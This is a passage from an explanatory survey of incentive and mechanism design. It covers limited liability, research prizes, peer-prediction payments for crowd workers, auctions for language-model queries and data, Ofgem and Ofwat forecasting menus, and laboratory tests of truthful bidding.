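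The second report raises no such problem when it concerns only the agent's own costs. In *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (2026), participants first report how likely different future costs are, and later report the actual costs. A standard payment gives them an incentive to report the actual costs truthfully whatever the others report, and to report the likelihoods truthfully if the others are honest.

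*An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023) puts the extra incentive in the first stage instead. The designer pays bidders for the information they report, then publishes the odds implied by their reports, without revealing who reported what. All bidders then have the same information about the uncertain facts, so what one bidder knows no longer changes what the object is worth to another. The designer can then use an ordinary Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction to decide who gets what.

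## What to do when pay cannot follow the revealed value

### Agents who cannot pay a fine

In the auction of Porter and colleagues, firm A had to pay the buyer $40 if the job failed. Suppose neither firm has any money, so the buyer waives the charges. Firm B, which succeeds half the time at a cost of $10, can now claim a success probability of 0.95 and win. It receives $30 after a success and owes nothing after a failure, so it makes $5 on average, and the buyer has hired the worse firm. She could give each firm $40 in advance to cover a possible charge. That wouldn't affect their bids, but she would spend $80 to be able to collect a $40 charge.

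Limited liability also raises the rent of a single agent. Suppose a success is worth $100 and the agent is equally likely to be able or less able. Working costs an able agent $20 and raises his probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9. It costs a less able agent $24 and raises his probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The increase is 0.4 for both types, so the able agent needs a bonus of $50 to work and the less able one needs $60. The buyer wants both types to work, so she offers $60 for a success and charges whatever entry fee the agent can afford.

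| Entry fee | Less able agent's profit | Able agent's profit | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $0 | $16 | $50 |
| $9 | $9 | $25 | $41 |
| $0 | $18 | $34 | $32 |

Without a fee, even the less able agent earns a rent, because he could take the job, do nothing and still expect 0.3 × $60 = $18. Cutting the bonus to $50 would lower the buyer's average profit to $30, because the less able agent would then take the job and shirk. Every dollar the agent can put up in advance saves the buyer a dollar of rent, so even a deposit smaller than the full fee is worth having.

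### When only the buyer can judge the work

Suppose a client promises a designer a $50 bonus for good work, and only the client can tell whether the work is good. After delivery, the client saves $50 by calling it bad, and no court can contradict her. A designer who expects this won't make the effort.

Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) studies research with this problem and proposes a tournament with a prize fixed in advance. The sponsor has to pay the prize to one contestant, so she saves nothing by understating the quality of the entries. As with the logo contest, a court only has to check whether she paid someone, not how good the entries were.

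*Prizes and Lemons* (Ding and Wolfstetter, 2009) analyses such a prize for two innovators whose results depend on luck, like the equally skilled designers in the earlier logo example. Suppose each can spend $100 to develop an idea whose value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,200. A prize of $200 then just covers their combined costs.

The commitment weakens if the buyer adds a condition that only she can judge. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea. Ding and Wolfstetter recount that astronomers dominated the prize committee and tried to withhold the money from John Harrison, who had solved the problem with a clock. A minimum quality requirement also weakens the commitment unless outsiders can check it, as they could with Netflix's 10% target.

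Fixed prizes can also limit the effect of a lenient reviewer. Letina, Liu and Netzer consider a reviewer who may favour the agents to a degree unknown to the buyer. If pay depended only on his ratings, he could raise everyone's pay by rating them all highly. With a fixed set of prizes, he can't raise the total paid out, and agents still have to compete for their share.

The main drawback of a fixed prize is that it doesn't rise with the value of the work, so the best work may never enter the contest. Suppose one of Ding and Wolfstetter's innovators has an idea worth $1,200. If he submits it, he wins $200. If he holds it back, the buyer gets his rival's idea, worth $600 on average. He can then offer his own and bargain for half of the extra $600, or $300. If the rival always submits, any innovator whose idea is worth more than $800 does better by staying out. To keep everyone in, the buyer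 would have to raise the prize to $300.

Ding and Wolfstetter give the example of John Wesley Hyatt, who saw an advertisement offering $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. He invented celluloid, but instead of claiming the prize he patented it and licensed it for products from film to dental plates. Their model assumes that the idea is valuable only to the buyer. Celluloid had other uses, so even a prize equal to its value in billiard balls might not have persuaded him to enter it for the prize.

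The buyer can make the reward rise with quality by letting contestants name their own prizes. If one entry is worth $900 to her and another $700, the better one can cost up to $200 more and still win. She has no reason to lie about the entries' values, because she picks the better deal and pays the price its maker asked. A second-price version wouldn't work, because she could exaggerate the value of the losing entry to cut the payment.

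*Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2000) studies buyers who can't charge entry fees because of bankruptcy concerns or legal restrictions. According to the published version (2003), the best method in a large class of contests is to invite two suppliers to innovate and then have each bid the size of its own prize. If one supplier is stronger, the buyer should handicap it.

But in that model effort determines quality. If quality depends on luck, as in the two-innovator example, letting innovators name their own prizes gives them no useful incentive. The price then averages $400, the typical gap between two ideas, instead of $200. Charging each innovator a $100 entry fee would recover the difference, but only if they have the money. Ding and Wolfstetter find that if the buyer can't refuse to bargain with innovators who stay out of the contest, the best fixed-prize tournament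 does at least as well as the best auction.

She can also reward the agent partly with future work. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) studies a buyer who needs a firm to carry out the idea afterwards, when each firm privately knows its own cost of doing so. The best mechanism favours the innovator in awarding that contract if the idea's value is above a threshold, and handicaps it if the value is below. The innovator's reward therefore rises with the idea's value, but the innovator sometimes gets the contract even though another firm could do the job more cheaply.

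### Learning quality over many tasks

One answer from a language model says little about how often the model is right, but thousands of answers say a lot. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, design a platform that buys answers to a long series of similar queries. Providers don't know in advance what a typical query will cost them, and the platform doesn't know how good their answers will be. It scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the user sets a minimum average score. After giving every provider one query to start with, the platform repeats these steps:

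1. Each provider bids an amount for the next query.
2. The platform keeps a provider in the qualified set if its average score so far, plus a margin of error, reaches the minimum.
3. If any qualified provider has answered fewer queries than a slowly rising quota, the platform picks one of these at random and pays it c, the most a query can cost.
4. Otherwise it subtracts c times the margin of error from each bid and picks the provider with the lowest result. It pays that provider the highest bid that would still have won, up to c.

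With N providers, the margin of error for one that has answered m queries is

β(m) = √( ln(2π²Nm²/(3δ)) / (2m) )

where δ limits the chance that the platform ever wrongly excludes a qualified provider. With four providers and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.28 after 100 answers, 0.10 after 1,000 and 0.035 after 10,000.

If b is a provider's bid, the winner i receives

cβ(mᵢ) + min over the others of (bⱼ − cβ(mⱼ))

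Suppose provider A bids $43 per million queries, B bids $51, and c is $100. If both have answered equally many queries, A wins and receives $51, as in an ordinary second-price auction. If A has answered 10,000 queries and B only 1,000, their adjusted bids are $39.50 and $41. A still wins but receives only $44.50, because the platform gives B an advantage while it learns about B's quality.

As in the gate auction, a provider's bid doesn't affect what it receives if it wins. If it wants to do as well as possible in the worst case, its best bid is therefore its average cost so far. It doesn't know its rivals' costs or whether another query will follow, and the worst case is that this query is the last. A provider that knew many more queries were coming might accept a loss now to learn its costs, but Rontogiannis and colleagues show that the gain per query from any such deviation shrinks towards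 zero over a long series.

If all providers bid this way, nearly all queries eventually go to the cheapest qualified provider, and the average payment approaches the second-lowest cost among qualified providers. Users therefore pay less than under fixed prices if that second-lowest cost is below the cheapest provider's listed price, and more if it is above. Rontogiannis and colleagues tested both cases with 70,000 simulated queries to small Llama and Qwen models. The table shows results from near the end of the series.

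| | Graduate science questions | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified providers | 2 of 4 | 3 of 9 |
| Second-lowest cost, compared with the winner's listed price | 6% below | 71% above |
| Payment, excluding random trials | 12% below | 37% above |
| Payment, including random trials | 10% below | 51% above |
| Share of queries going to the cheapest qualified provider | 97% | 96% |

The simulated providers bid as the theory prescribes, and their costs are listed prices divided by 1.25, so the experiment doesn't show whether real providers would bid honestly. Users also pay for the trials, although the cheapest provider benefits from them. The platform needs many queries to tell similar providers apart. On the science questions, it needed about 11,000 queries to rule out a model whose accuracy was 0.037 too low.

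The model also treats each provider's quality as fixed, so it doesn't cover a provider that builds up a good record and then switches to a cheaper model. The poor answers that followed would lower a long-run average only slowly.

### Testing a single large order

A buyer who places one large order can test what she receives, though she can't learn from repeated tasks. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, consider a buyer who wants to estimate some quantity. Each seller knows how noisy its data are, as measured by a number V. With n samples, the buyer's average squared error is V/n.

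The mechanism gives each seller a score equal to its price per sample times its V. This score is the seller's price for a unit of information. The seller with the lowest score wins, and its price per sample is set to the runner-up's score divided by the winner's V. The buyer then orders as many samples as she wants at that price.

Suppose seller 1 has V = 4 and a cost of $2 per sample, so its score is 8, and seller 2 has a score of 10. The table shows what happens if the buyer trusts seller 1's report of its own quality and values accuracy enough to order 400 samples at $2.50 each.

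| | Seller 1 reports V = 4 | Seller 1 claims V = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per sample | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Samples ordered | 400 | 200 |
| Total payment | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Seller's profit | $200 | $600 |
| Buyer's squared error | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A seller that exaggerates its quality delivers half as much data for the same money. The buyer can respond by estimating V from the delivered data and refusing to pay if the estimate is worse than the claim. But a test this strict would drive honest sellers away, because an honest claim would fail about half the time by chance and seller 1 would lose $300 on average. If the test allows for chance and fails an honest seller only 5% of the time, seller 1 makes $150.

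With such a test, Hu and colleagues prove that each seller has a nearly honest report that is close to its best choice. The seller claims slightly worse quality than it has, to lower its risk of failing the test, and adds a little to its price to cover the remaining risk. Both adjustments shrink towards zero as the order grows. The buyer still bears the usual cost of a second-price rule, which in this example makes her combined cost of error and payment 12% higher than if she could buy from seller 1 at cost. In simulations based on human labels for images, sellers exaggerated as much as they could without a test. A lenient test brought their claims close to the truth, while a strict one led them to understate their quality much more.

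In the main version, the buyer keeps the data and pays nothing if the seller fails the test, so she would gain by announcing a failure whatever the data showed. The results assume that she runs the test honestly, which in practice may require a neutral party.

### Paying workers for agreeing with each other

Sometimes checking the work costs too much. A website might hire thousands of people to label images as clean or offensive because its own staff can't look at them all. It can send each image to two workers and pay them if they agree, but then both can get paid by always answering "clean" without looking.

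*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removes that temptation by comparing answers across images. A pair of workers scores 1 point if they agree on an image and 0 if they don't. The site then subtracts the probability that they would have agreed by chance, estimated from how often each says "clean" about other images.

Suppose 80% of the images are clean, and a worker who looks properly is right 90% of the time.

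| What the two workers do | Chance of agreeing | Amount subtracted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both look and answer honestly | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| One looks, the other always says "clean" | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both always say "clean" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both say "clean" for even-numbered images only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If looking properly costs a worker 10 cents, the site can pay 60 cents a point, and honest workers earn about 12 cents an image. But a worker who disagrees with his partner can get a negative score. To avoid charging him, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 point to every score. The site then pays an honest worker about 72 cents for 10 cents' worth of work, and a worker who never looks gets 60 cents.

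Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest work by everyone is the equilibrium that pays workers the most. In some earlier schemes, blind agreement paid more than honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that workers don't know who their partners are, because two workers who could arrange to use the even-numbered rule would earn more than twice as much as honest ones (last row of the table).

Even without collusion, workers may all settle on not looking. If everyone else always says "clean", a worker who starts looking spends 10 cents' worth of effort on each image and still scores zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that this equilibrium disappears if there is any chance that a trusted worker is judging each image. But the payment must be large enough for that chance to justify the effort. If a worker's partner is trusted one time in 20, a worker who looks when other untrusted workers don't earns about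 0.01 points an image, so the site must pay nearly $10 a point. At that rate, the site pays each worker about $2 an image once everyone looks.

These schemes also make honesty best only for a worker's average score, which isn't enough if workers care about something else. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that employers often pay a bonus only for scores above some threshold. One of the schemes they examine gives more points for agreeing on a rare answer, so in the image example, agreeing on "offensive" earns the top score. If there is one image and the site pays a bonus only for the top score, an honest worker gets the bonus 17% of the time, while a worker who always says "offensive" without looking gets it 26% of the time.

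The site can avoid this by turning each score into a lottery ticket for a single fixed prize, so that a higher average score always means a better chance of winning. But luck then hides much of the difference between careful and careless work. For questions with two possible answers, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues propose a less noisy method that pays for plain agreement again. Paying for agreement encourages workers to lean towards the common answer. Suppose "clean" is the common answer and workers are right only 70% of the time. A worker who thought an image was offensive would know that his partner would probably say "clean", so he would say it too. To prevent this, the method fixes how often each answer may appear. If a worker says "clean" for 70 images out of 100 and the limit is 50, the site changes 20 of those answers at random, so leaning towards "clean" no longer helps him. Their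 stronger guarantee for this method doesn't extend to questions with more than two answers.

Some schemes also require the buyer to know in advance how closely workers' answers should match. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the buyer to learn this over many rounds. She starts with payments that would keep workers honest under a wide range of possibilities, then cuts them as her estimates improve. Honest reporting remains best with high probability, and the extra cost per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

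The method assumes that workers care only about the current round. A worker who looked further ahead might distort his answers now to get higher payments later, as firms do under the ratchet effect. The method also can't rule out that all workers swap the labels, calling offensive images "clean" and clean ones "offensive". Swapped answers carry as much information as honest ones, so comparing workers' answers with each other can't reveal the swap. The buyer needs some outside knowledge, such as the correct labels for a few images.

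### Testing candidates in turn

A buyer can sometimes check whether a solution works, but only by trying candidates one at a time. Each trial takes time, and the agents know more than she does about which candidates are likely to succeed.

*Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (Sompolinsky, Newman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for software that carries out financial instructions, such as "sell if the price falls below this level", while the agents who gave them are offline. The software checks the conditions one after another and carries out the first instruction whose condition holds. Agents want their instructions carried out, so here they pay to have them checked.

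If a candidate is worth v when it succeeds, succeeds with probability p, and each trial reduces the value of whatever follows by a factor d, the best order ranks candidates by

pv / (1 − d + dp)

In one of their examples, d is 0.9, and the agents report a 50% chance for candidate A and an 80% chance for candidate B.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it succeeds | 10 | 6 |
| Reported chance of success | 0.5 | 0.8 |
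| Index | 9.09 | 5.85 |
| Position | First | Second, if A fails |
| Charge in advance | 5 | 2.16 |

B is more likely to succeed, but trying A first yields 7.16 on average, compared with 5.70 for trying B first. Each agent pays in advance what its candidate is expected to contribute according to the reports. If several agents report on the same candidate, the one with the highest estimate takes it on and pays.

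Exaggerating raises an agent's charge, but the agent can gain by understating its estimate. A's agent expects to gain 0.5 × 10 = 5 and pays 5, so an honest report earns it nothing. If the next-highest estimate for A is 0.3, the agent can report just over 0.3, keep first place and pay about 3. This raises the charge for B, which depends on A's reported chance of failing, so B's agent has a reason to change its report too.

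Competition limits this underbidding. Sompolinsky and colleagues prove that the mechanism collects at least a constant fraction of the best possible revenue in the equilibria they consider if, for each candidate, enough agents have estimates close to the highest one. The number of agents needed per candidate doesn't grow with the number of candidates. Without a close rival, the fraction can be arbitrarily small. They haven't shown that a suitable equilibrium always exists.

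The measure of the best possible revenue leaves out income from bets. Two agents who disagree about the odds may each expect to profit from a bet against the other, so each would pay the mechanism to take part. The mechanism could then collect any amount even if no candidate were worth anything.

In a second version, the agents also report what a success is worth to them. One agent can supply the probability while another supplies the value and pays the second-highest reported value if the candidate succeeds. An agent who cares about a single candidate and reports only its value does best to report it honestly. The agent who supplies the probability still pays in advance, even for a candidate that the software never checks, so it needs money to take part.

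## Checking whether the reports were truthful

Agents can give false reports even when a mechanism is truthful in theory. The buyer can't easily detect them, because she usually can't see the agents' abilities even after the job. If a firm forecasts that a job will cost £110 million and then does it for £95 million, she doesn't know what it expected when it made the forecast. Researchers have approached the problem in three ways.

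| Method | What the researcher knows about true costs | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Compare forecasts with later spending | Only what the firm finally spent | Whether a gap came from padding, later savings or luck |
| Assign costs to people in a laboratory | Everything, because she assigned them | Whether companies with more at stake behave the same way |
| Estimate costs from a model of behaviour | What the model implies, given the firm's choices | Whether firms behave as the model assumes |

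### Ofgem's menu

British regulators have left a long record of forecasts and later spending. Ofgem introduced a menu called the Information Quality Incentive for electricity distribution companies in 2004. The menu at first covered only capital spending, according to *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which the consultancy CEPA wrote for Ofgem. Ofgem later applied the menu to total spending in RIIO-1, a round of price controls that began in 2013 for gas networks and electricity transmission and in 2015 for electricity distribution.

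The menu worked like Ofwat's matrix. The ratio of a company's forecast to Ofgem's own estimate determined the company's share of any later savings and its upfront reward or penalty.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015), a ruling on an appeal against Ofgem, sets out the payments for electricity distribution. For each £100 million of Ofgem's estimate, a company that forecast £110 million and spent £95 million received £4.2 million. If it had forecast £95 million, it would have received £4.8 million. A company that expected to spend £110 million and then found £15 million of savings has the same record as one that expected to spend £95 million all along but forecast £110 million. Padding the forecast cost the second company only about £0.6 million.

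Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, reported that companies' forecasts in RIIO-1 had been systematically higher than what they now expected to spend. The gaps ranged from 1% to 23%, depending on the sector and whether Ofgem had accepted a company's plan early. Ofgem said some of the difference might reflect real efficiency and better service, but companies might also have forecast more than they expected to spend at the time.

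The slides also show that the menu did little to discourage padding. In gas distribution, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million received only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast £85 million.

### Padding, efficiency or luck

If companies forecast honestly and missed only by luck, some would overspend and others would underspend. Underspending nearly always is therefore evidence that they padded their forecasts. But companies in one industry also share much of their luck. If steel or wages turn out cheaper than everyone expected, all of them underspend, even if their forecasts were honest. A single price control therefore amounts to one observation, however many companies it covers.

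CEPA found several examples of shared luck. Favourable input prices alone added 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points to the return on equity of gas networks and National Grid's electricity transmission business over the first four years. Gas distributors also gained from a change in safety policy that let them replace iron mains more cheaply, because Ofgem had based their allowances on the earlier approach. In Scotland, transmission companies received money for connecting power stations that developers then delayed or cancelled.

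CEPA also found evidence of real efficiency, since most companies were underspending while improving their performance against service targets. Its assessment was provisional because it had only four years of data for most sectors and two for electricity distribution, and it relied on company figures that it had not verified.

These findings mainly compare spending with the allowances Ofgem set, which were usually below the companies' forecasts. Underspending doesn't show whether those forecasts were honest. A company can underspend a generous allowance even if its forecast was honest, but an inflated forecast can also help to produce a generous allowance.

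CEPA lists three conditions under which the menu works as intended. Companies must be risk-neutral, the return Ofgem allows them must equal their actual cost of capital, and they must believe that their forecasts can't influence Ofgem's estimate. The last condition matters a great deal, for the same reason as in Ofwat's matrix. If Ofgem's estimate rises by a tenth of any overstatement, a company that expects to spend £100 million does best under the electricity distribution menu by forecasting about £112 million.

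A small leak could therefore produce gaps like those in Ofgem's chart even if no company ignored the menu. The leak was probably larger in transmission, where Ofgem had few similar companies to compare and assessed individual projects that the companies had proposed. In electricity distribution, Ofgem could compare 14 companies, but its benchmark still came partly from the costs they had submitted.

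### A change after the plans were in

Ofgem also changed one of the menu's terms after companies had submitted their forecasts. In March 2013 it said an electricity distribution company would earn exactly its cost of capital if its forecast matched Ofgem's estimate and it then spent that amount. Ofgem planned to base its estimates on the most efficient quarter of companies.

After the companies submitted their plans, Ofgem lowered its estimates to reflect its own view of input prices and the savings available from smart-grid technology. None of the ten companies still under review would then have earned an upfront reward, and together they would have faced net penalties of about £290 million. In 2014 Ofgem therefore made the menu more generous, by about £1.7 million for each £100 million of its estimates. This cut the net penalties to £3 million.

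British Gas, which pays network charges as an electricity supplier, appealed. It argued that a change made after companies had submitted their forecasts couldn't improve those forecasts, and that companies would expect similar leniency next time. Ofgem accepted that the change had no effect on the current forecasts. But Ofgem had led companies to expect that the best of them would earn rewards, and it said that withholding those rewards after changing its own method would damage its credibility in later reviews.

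The CMA recognised that adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change which forecast pays best, so the dispute was about what companies would expect in future. If they believe a regulator will raise everyone's payment whenever forecasts are high, the whole industry has less to lose by forecasting high. A regulator that breaks an apparent promise to reward good forecasts also weakens the incentive to make them. Both arguments rest on the need for commitment described earlier.

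In September 2015 the CMA decided that Ofgem was not wrong to make some adjustment. Ofgem had changed its approach without warning, in areas where forecasting was difficult, and could reasonably consider how this would affect later reviews. But the CMA found the adjustment too large. An approach based on the most efficient quarter implied that about four of the 14 companies should qualify for an upfront reward, but Ofgem's cut-off let in six. Companies had qualified with forecasts of up to 110.4% of Ofgem's estimate, and the CMA lowered this limit to 107.77%.

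The ruling raised the companies' net penalties from £3 million to £81 million and cut their revenue by about £105 million over eight years, including the effect on tax. The exact limit depended on which spreadsheet function was used to calculate the upper quartile. British Gas had calculated it as 106.9 from the same scores, and the CMA chose the function that Ofgem normally used.

### Ofwat's menus

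Ofwat began using menus for water companies' capital spending in 2009 and extended them to total spending in 2014. In the 2014 version, companies submitted business plans, Ofwat published its final estimates, and then each company made its final menu choice. This new order meant that Ofwat could no longer use the choices to improve its estimates, which removed much of the menus' value for finding out costs.

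A position of 100 means that the company expects to spend what Ofwat estimated. In January 2015 six companies changed seven of the 28 choices that Ofwat lists, each time to a position lower than their plans implied.

| Company and service | Position implied by its plan | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Northumbrian, water | 98.3 | 94.0 |
| Northumbrian, wastewater | 98.4 | 94.0 |
| Bristol, water | 130.0 | 125.0 |
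| Dee Valley, water | 103.8 | 100.0 |
| South East, water | 103.1 | 100.0 |
| Southern, wastewater | 102.0 | 100.0 |
| South West, wastewater | 100.2 | 99.5 |

Anglian Water's discussion draft *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) gives other reasons for several of the moves that looked like companies correcting padded plans. Dee Valley and South East chose 100 for simplicity, because Ofwat had calculated their service rewards and penalties on that basis and any other choice would have meant recalculating them. Northumbrian wanted to stretch itself and match the efficiency of other companies. Bristol, whose position was far from everyone else's, may have been thinking about its coming appeal against Ofwat's decision.

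Money gave the companies little reason to choose carefully. Anglian Water calculated what a company would earn if it left its choice at 100 and what it would earn if it chose the amount it actually went on to spend. The table gives the first reward and the difference between the two, as percentages of Ofwat's estimate:

| Saving against Ofwat's estimate | Reward with the choice left at 100 | Extra reward for an exact choice |
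|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.50 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| 15% | 7.50 | 0.23 |

Anglian Water calculated that a company that knew it could save 10% would gain only 0.10% of Ofwat's estimate by saying so. It also asked the regulation managers of all 18 companies to rate how important their menu choice had been, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eleven of the 12 who replied rated it 1 or 2. Ten gave a 4 or 5 to Ofwat's grading of business plans, which offered reputational and financial rewards and could make companies with weak plans resubmit them. Anglian Water was a regulated company arguing for an end to menus, but its calculation follows from the published terms.

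For the 2019 review Ofwat adopted a cost-sharing table instead, which Ofgem described in its 2018 slides. There was no upfront payment, and a company with a lower plan kept a larger share of its savings. If Ofwat's estimate was 100, a company that spent 90 earned 6 if it had planned 90, but 6.5 if it had planned 80. If it spent 110, it lost 5 with either plan. A lower plan never did worse, so the honest plan was no longer the best one. The main reason not to plan too low was that Ofwat might use the plan to cut the company's allowance.

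### What replaced Ofgem's menu

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) dropped the menu for gas networks and electricity transmission from 2021. Some companies had argued that the menu would have worked better if Ofgem had published the detailed terms before they submitted their forecasts. Ofgem thought this wouldn't solve the main problem, which was that its own estimates depended too much on what the companies told it. It also called the menu complex and often misunderstood.

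Ofgem replaced the menu with two mechanisms. One determined each company's share of savings and overruns by how confidently Ofgem could estimate the company's costs independently. The rate was 50% for high-confidence costs and 15% for the rest, so a company with half its costs in each group had a 32.5% share. A company could raise its share by supplying evidence, such as the results of competitive tenders, but no longer by submitting a low forecast.

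One network company objected that this weakened the incentive to cut costs in the uncertain areas where good management mattered most. The menu theory described earlier supports part of the objection, because an able firm that knows it can reduce uncertain costs can no longer choose to bear a larger share of them.

The other mechanism, the Business Plan Incentive, rewarded or penalised companies for the plans themselves. A company received a reward if it forecast lower costs than Ofgem would otherwise have allowed. If Ofgem judged a cost in the less certain group to be poorly justified, it removed the cost from the allowance and charged a penalty of 10% of the amount removed. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) reports the results for eight companies. Five received rewards of up to £21.8 million, two received nothing, and National Grid's electricity transmission business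 paid a penalty of £64.1 million. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Sector Methodology Decision* (2020) included both mechanisms for electricity distribution, whose new controls began in 2023.

When Ofgem designed the next round, RIIO-3, some network companies suggested bringing the menu back. Ofgem instead kept the Business Plan Incentive and reduced it to three stages. The first penalises incomplete plans, the second rewards or penalises costs by comparing companies or judging the evidence, and the third scores the plan's clarity and commitments. Ofgem caps the total reward or penalty at 0.6 percentage points of return on equity.

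Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (December 2025) gave the results for prices from April 2026. All eight companies passed the completeness test. Their totals ranged from a penalty of 11.6 basis points for the gas distributor SGN, worth £16.8 million, to a reward of 11.8 basis points for Scottish Power's transmission business. Cadent, another gas distributor, received the largest sum, £26.1 million.

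These results depended heavily on Ofgem's model. In the draft decisions of July 2025, Northern Gas Networks earned 37.3 basis points for its comparative costs. After Ofgem received updated cost information and found an error in its gas distribution model, that figure fell to −0.4 in December.

Oxera's *BPI incentives at the RIIO-GD3 DD* (2025), which Northern Gas Networks commissioned, argues that the new incentive rewards companies for forecasting low costs even if they can't achieve them. The criticism has merit, even though a gas network paid for the report. Under the old menu, the payment was highest when forecast and spending matched, so a company lost money by forecasting too low as well as too high. Ofgem now sets the reward before the company spends the money. A company that overspends still bears part of the excess, but no payment depends on how accurate its forecast was. According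 to Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025), each company's share of savings or overruns is 50% in gas distribution and 39% in gas transmission, so these companies can't signal confidence by choosing a higher share.

Ofgem refused to change the incentive at that stage. It said that it had fixed the design before the companies wrote their plans and that changing it afterwards would not affect their behaviour. British Gas had made much the same argument against Ofgem ten years earlier.

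### Known costs in the laboratory

In a laboratory, an experimenter can assign each participant a cost or a value, run the mechanism for cash, and compare every bid with the assigned number. She can then tell whether a high bid reflects a high cost.

In tests of the second-price auction, people often don't bid their true value, even though a simple proof shows that doing so is optimal. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, found that only about three bids in ten matched the bidder's value, and most of the others were higher. In an auction for a job, the equivalent mistake is to ask for less than the work costs.

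One reason may be that a small lie costs the bidder little, as in Ofwat's menu, so bidders learn only slowly from experience that honesty is best. If the lowest rival bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between $30 and $60, the painter whose cost is $45 makes $3.75 on average by bidding honestly. If he bids $42, he still makes $3.60, because he loses money only when the rival's bid falls between $42 and $45.

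People do better when they can see why honesty is in their interest. Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) found that bidders in open auctions, where the price rises until only one is left, soon learned to drop out close to their values. Li (2017) offers an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. In an open auction for a job, the price falls, and a painter only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. If his cost is $45 and the price is $50, staying in can't hurt him, since he can still leave at $45. In a sealed auction, he has to think through every bid his rivals might make. In Li's experiment, people chose the honest strategy significantly more often in the open format.

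Misunderstanding can also produce false reports that look like real preferences. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave people a card that the experimenter would buy back for $2. People could also name a price at which they would sell it. If a randomly drawn price was at least as high as theirs, they received the drawn price, and otherwise they received $2. The best answer is therefore $2. Someone who asks for $3 when the draw is $2.50 gets $2 instead of $2.50.

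Only about one person in six named a price within five cents of $2 on the first attempt, and about three in ten did so on the second. Many seemed to think they would be paid the price they named, as in an ordinary sale. An observer who didn't know what the card was worth would have taken those answers for honest valuations. A buyer who treats agents' bids as their costs could make the same mistake.

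In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a scoring rule designed to make people report probabilities honestly. The rule gives a person who reports a probability q a chance 1 − (1 − q)² of winning a prize if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If the true probability is 20%, an honest report wins 84% of the time, a report of 30% wins 83%, and a report of 50% wins 75%.

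Because the experimenters had told participants the true odds, they could identify every false report. When they also explained the payments in full, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards the middle. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the details of the payments. This is a problem for a buyer who must show experienced bidders the terms of a contract before they sign it.

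These experiments test whether people report honestly when honesty is best for them. Hoppe and Schmitz's 2013 study, *Contracting under Incomplete Information and Social Preferences*, tested the wider theory of contracts with hidden information. In it, 720 people acted as principals and agents, and the agent could learn private information before the contract was signed. Both sides responded to changes in uncertainty broadly as the theory predicts. The principals' offers departed from the theory, and concern for the other party could partly explain why.

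*Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2015) reports an experiment with 954 participants on sales in which the buyer had hidden information. The results largely supported the theory that sellers use menus to separate buyers. But hidden information sometimes reduced the total gain from trade even in the good state, where theory predicts no loss. In the earlier piece-rate example, this would be like the most able agent doing less than the efficient 12 units. A menu can therefore separate types broadly as predicted and still lose more of the gain from trade than its designer calculated.

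Researchers have begun to run the same tests on software. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions among bidders based on GPT-4 language models. The models made some of the mistakes people make, and they bid closer to the theory in auctions where the honest strategy is easier to see. They also improved when the instructions prompted them to consider whether changing their bids would earn them more. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the results are better evidence about which auction rules are easy to follow than about how current software would bid. The 2026 simulated auctions for language-model queries, described earlier, didn't test how current software would bid either.

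### Estimating costs from choices

A third group of studies uses real firms but infers their hidden costs from a model. In the earlier example of Laffont and Tirole's menu, a firm with an innate cost of β makes an effort of 100 − β, so its final cost is 2β − 100. A researcher who sees a final cost of 84 can therefore infer that the firm's innate cost was 92 and its effort was 8.

Perrigne and Vuong (2011), in *Nonparametric Identification of a Contract Model with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, show that this kind of reasoning doesn't require assuming a particular formula for the burden of effort. With enough data on prices, quantities, costs and payments, a researcher can recover that burden and the distribution of firms' abilities from the contracts.

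But the inference assumes that each firm picked the contract meant for it. Suppose a firm with an innate cost of 90 misunderstood the menu and chose the contract for a firm at 92. Its final cost would also be 84, and the researcher would record it as an honest firm with an innate cost of 92. So the method can't show on its own that firms were honest. Perrigne and Vuong derive restrictions that the data must satisfy if the model is correct, so a researcher may be able to reject the model, but these restrictions wouldn't detect a lie that fits it.

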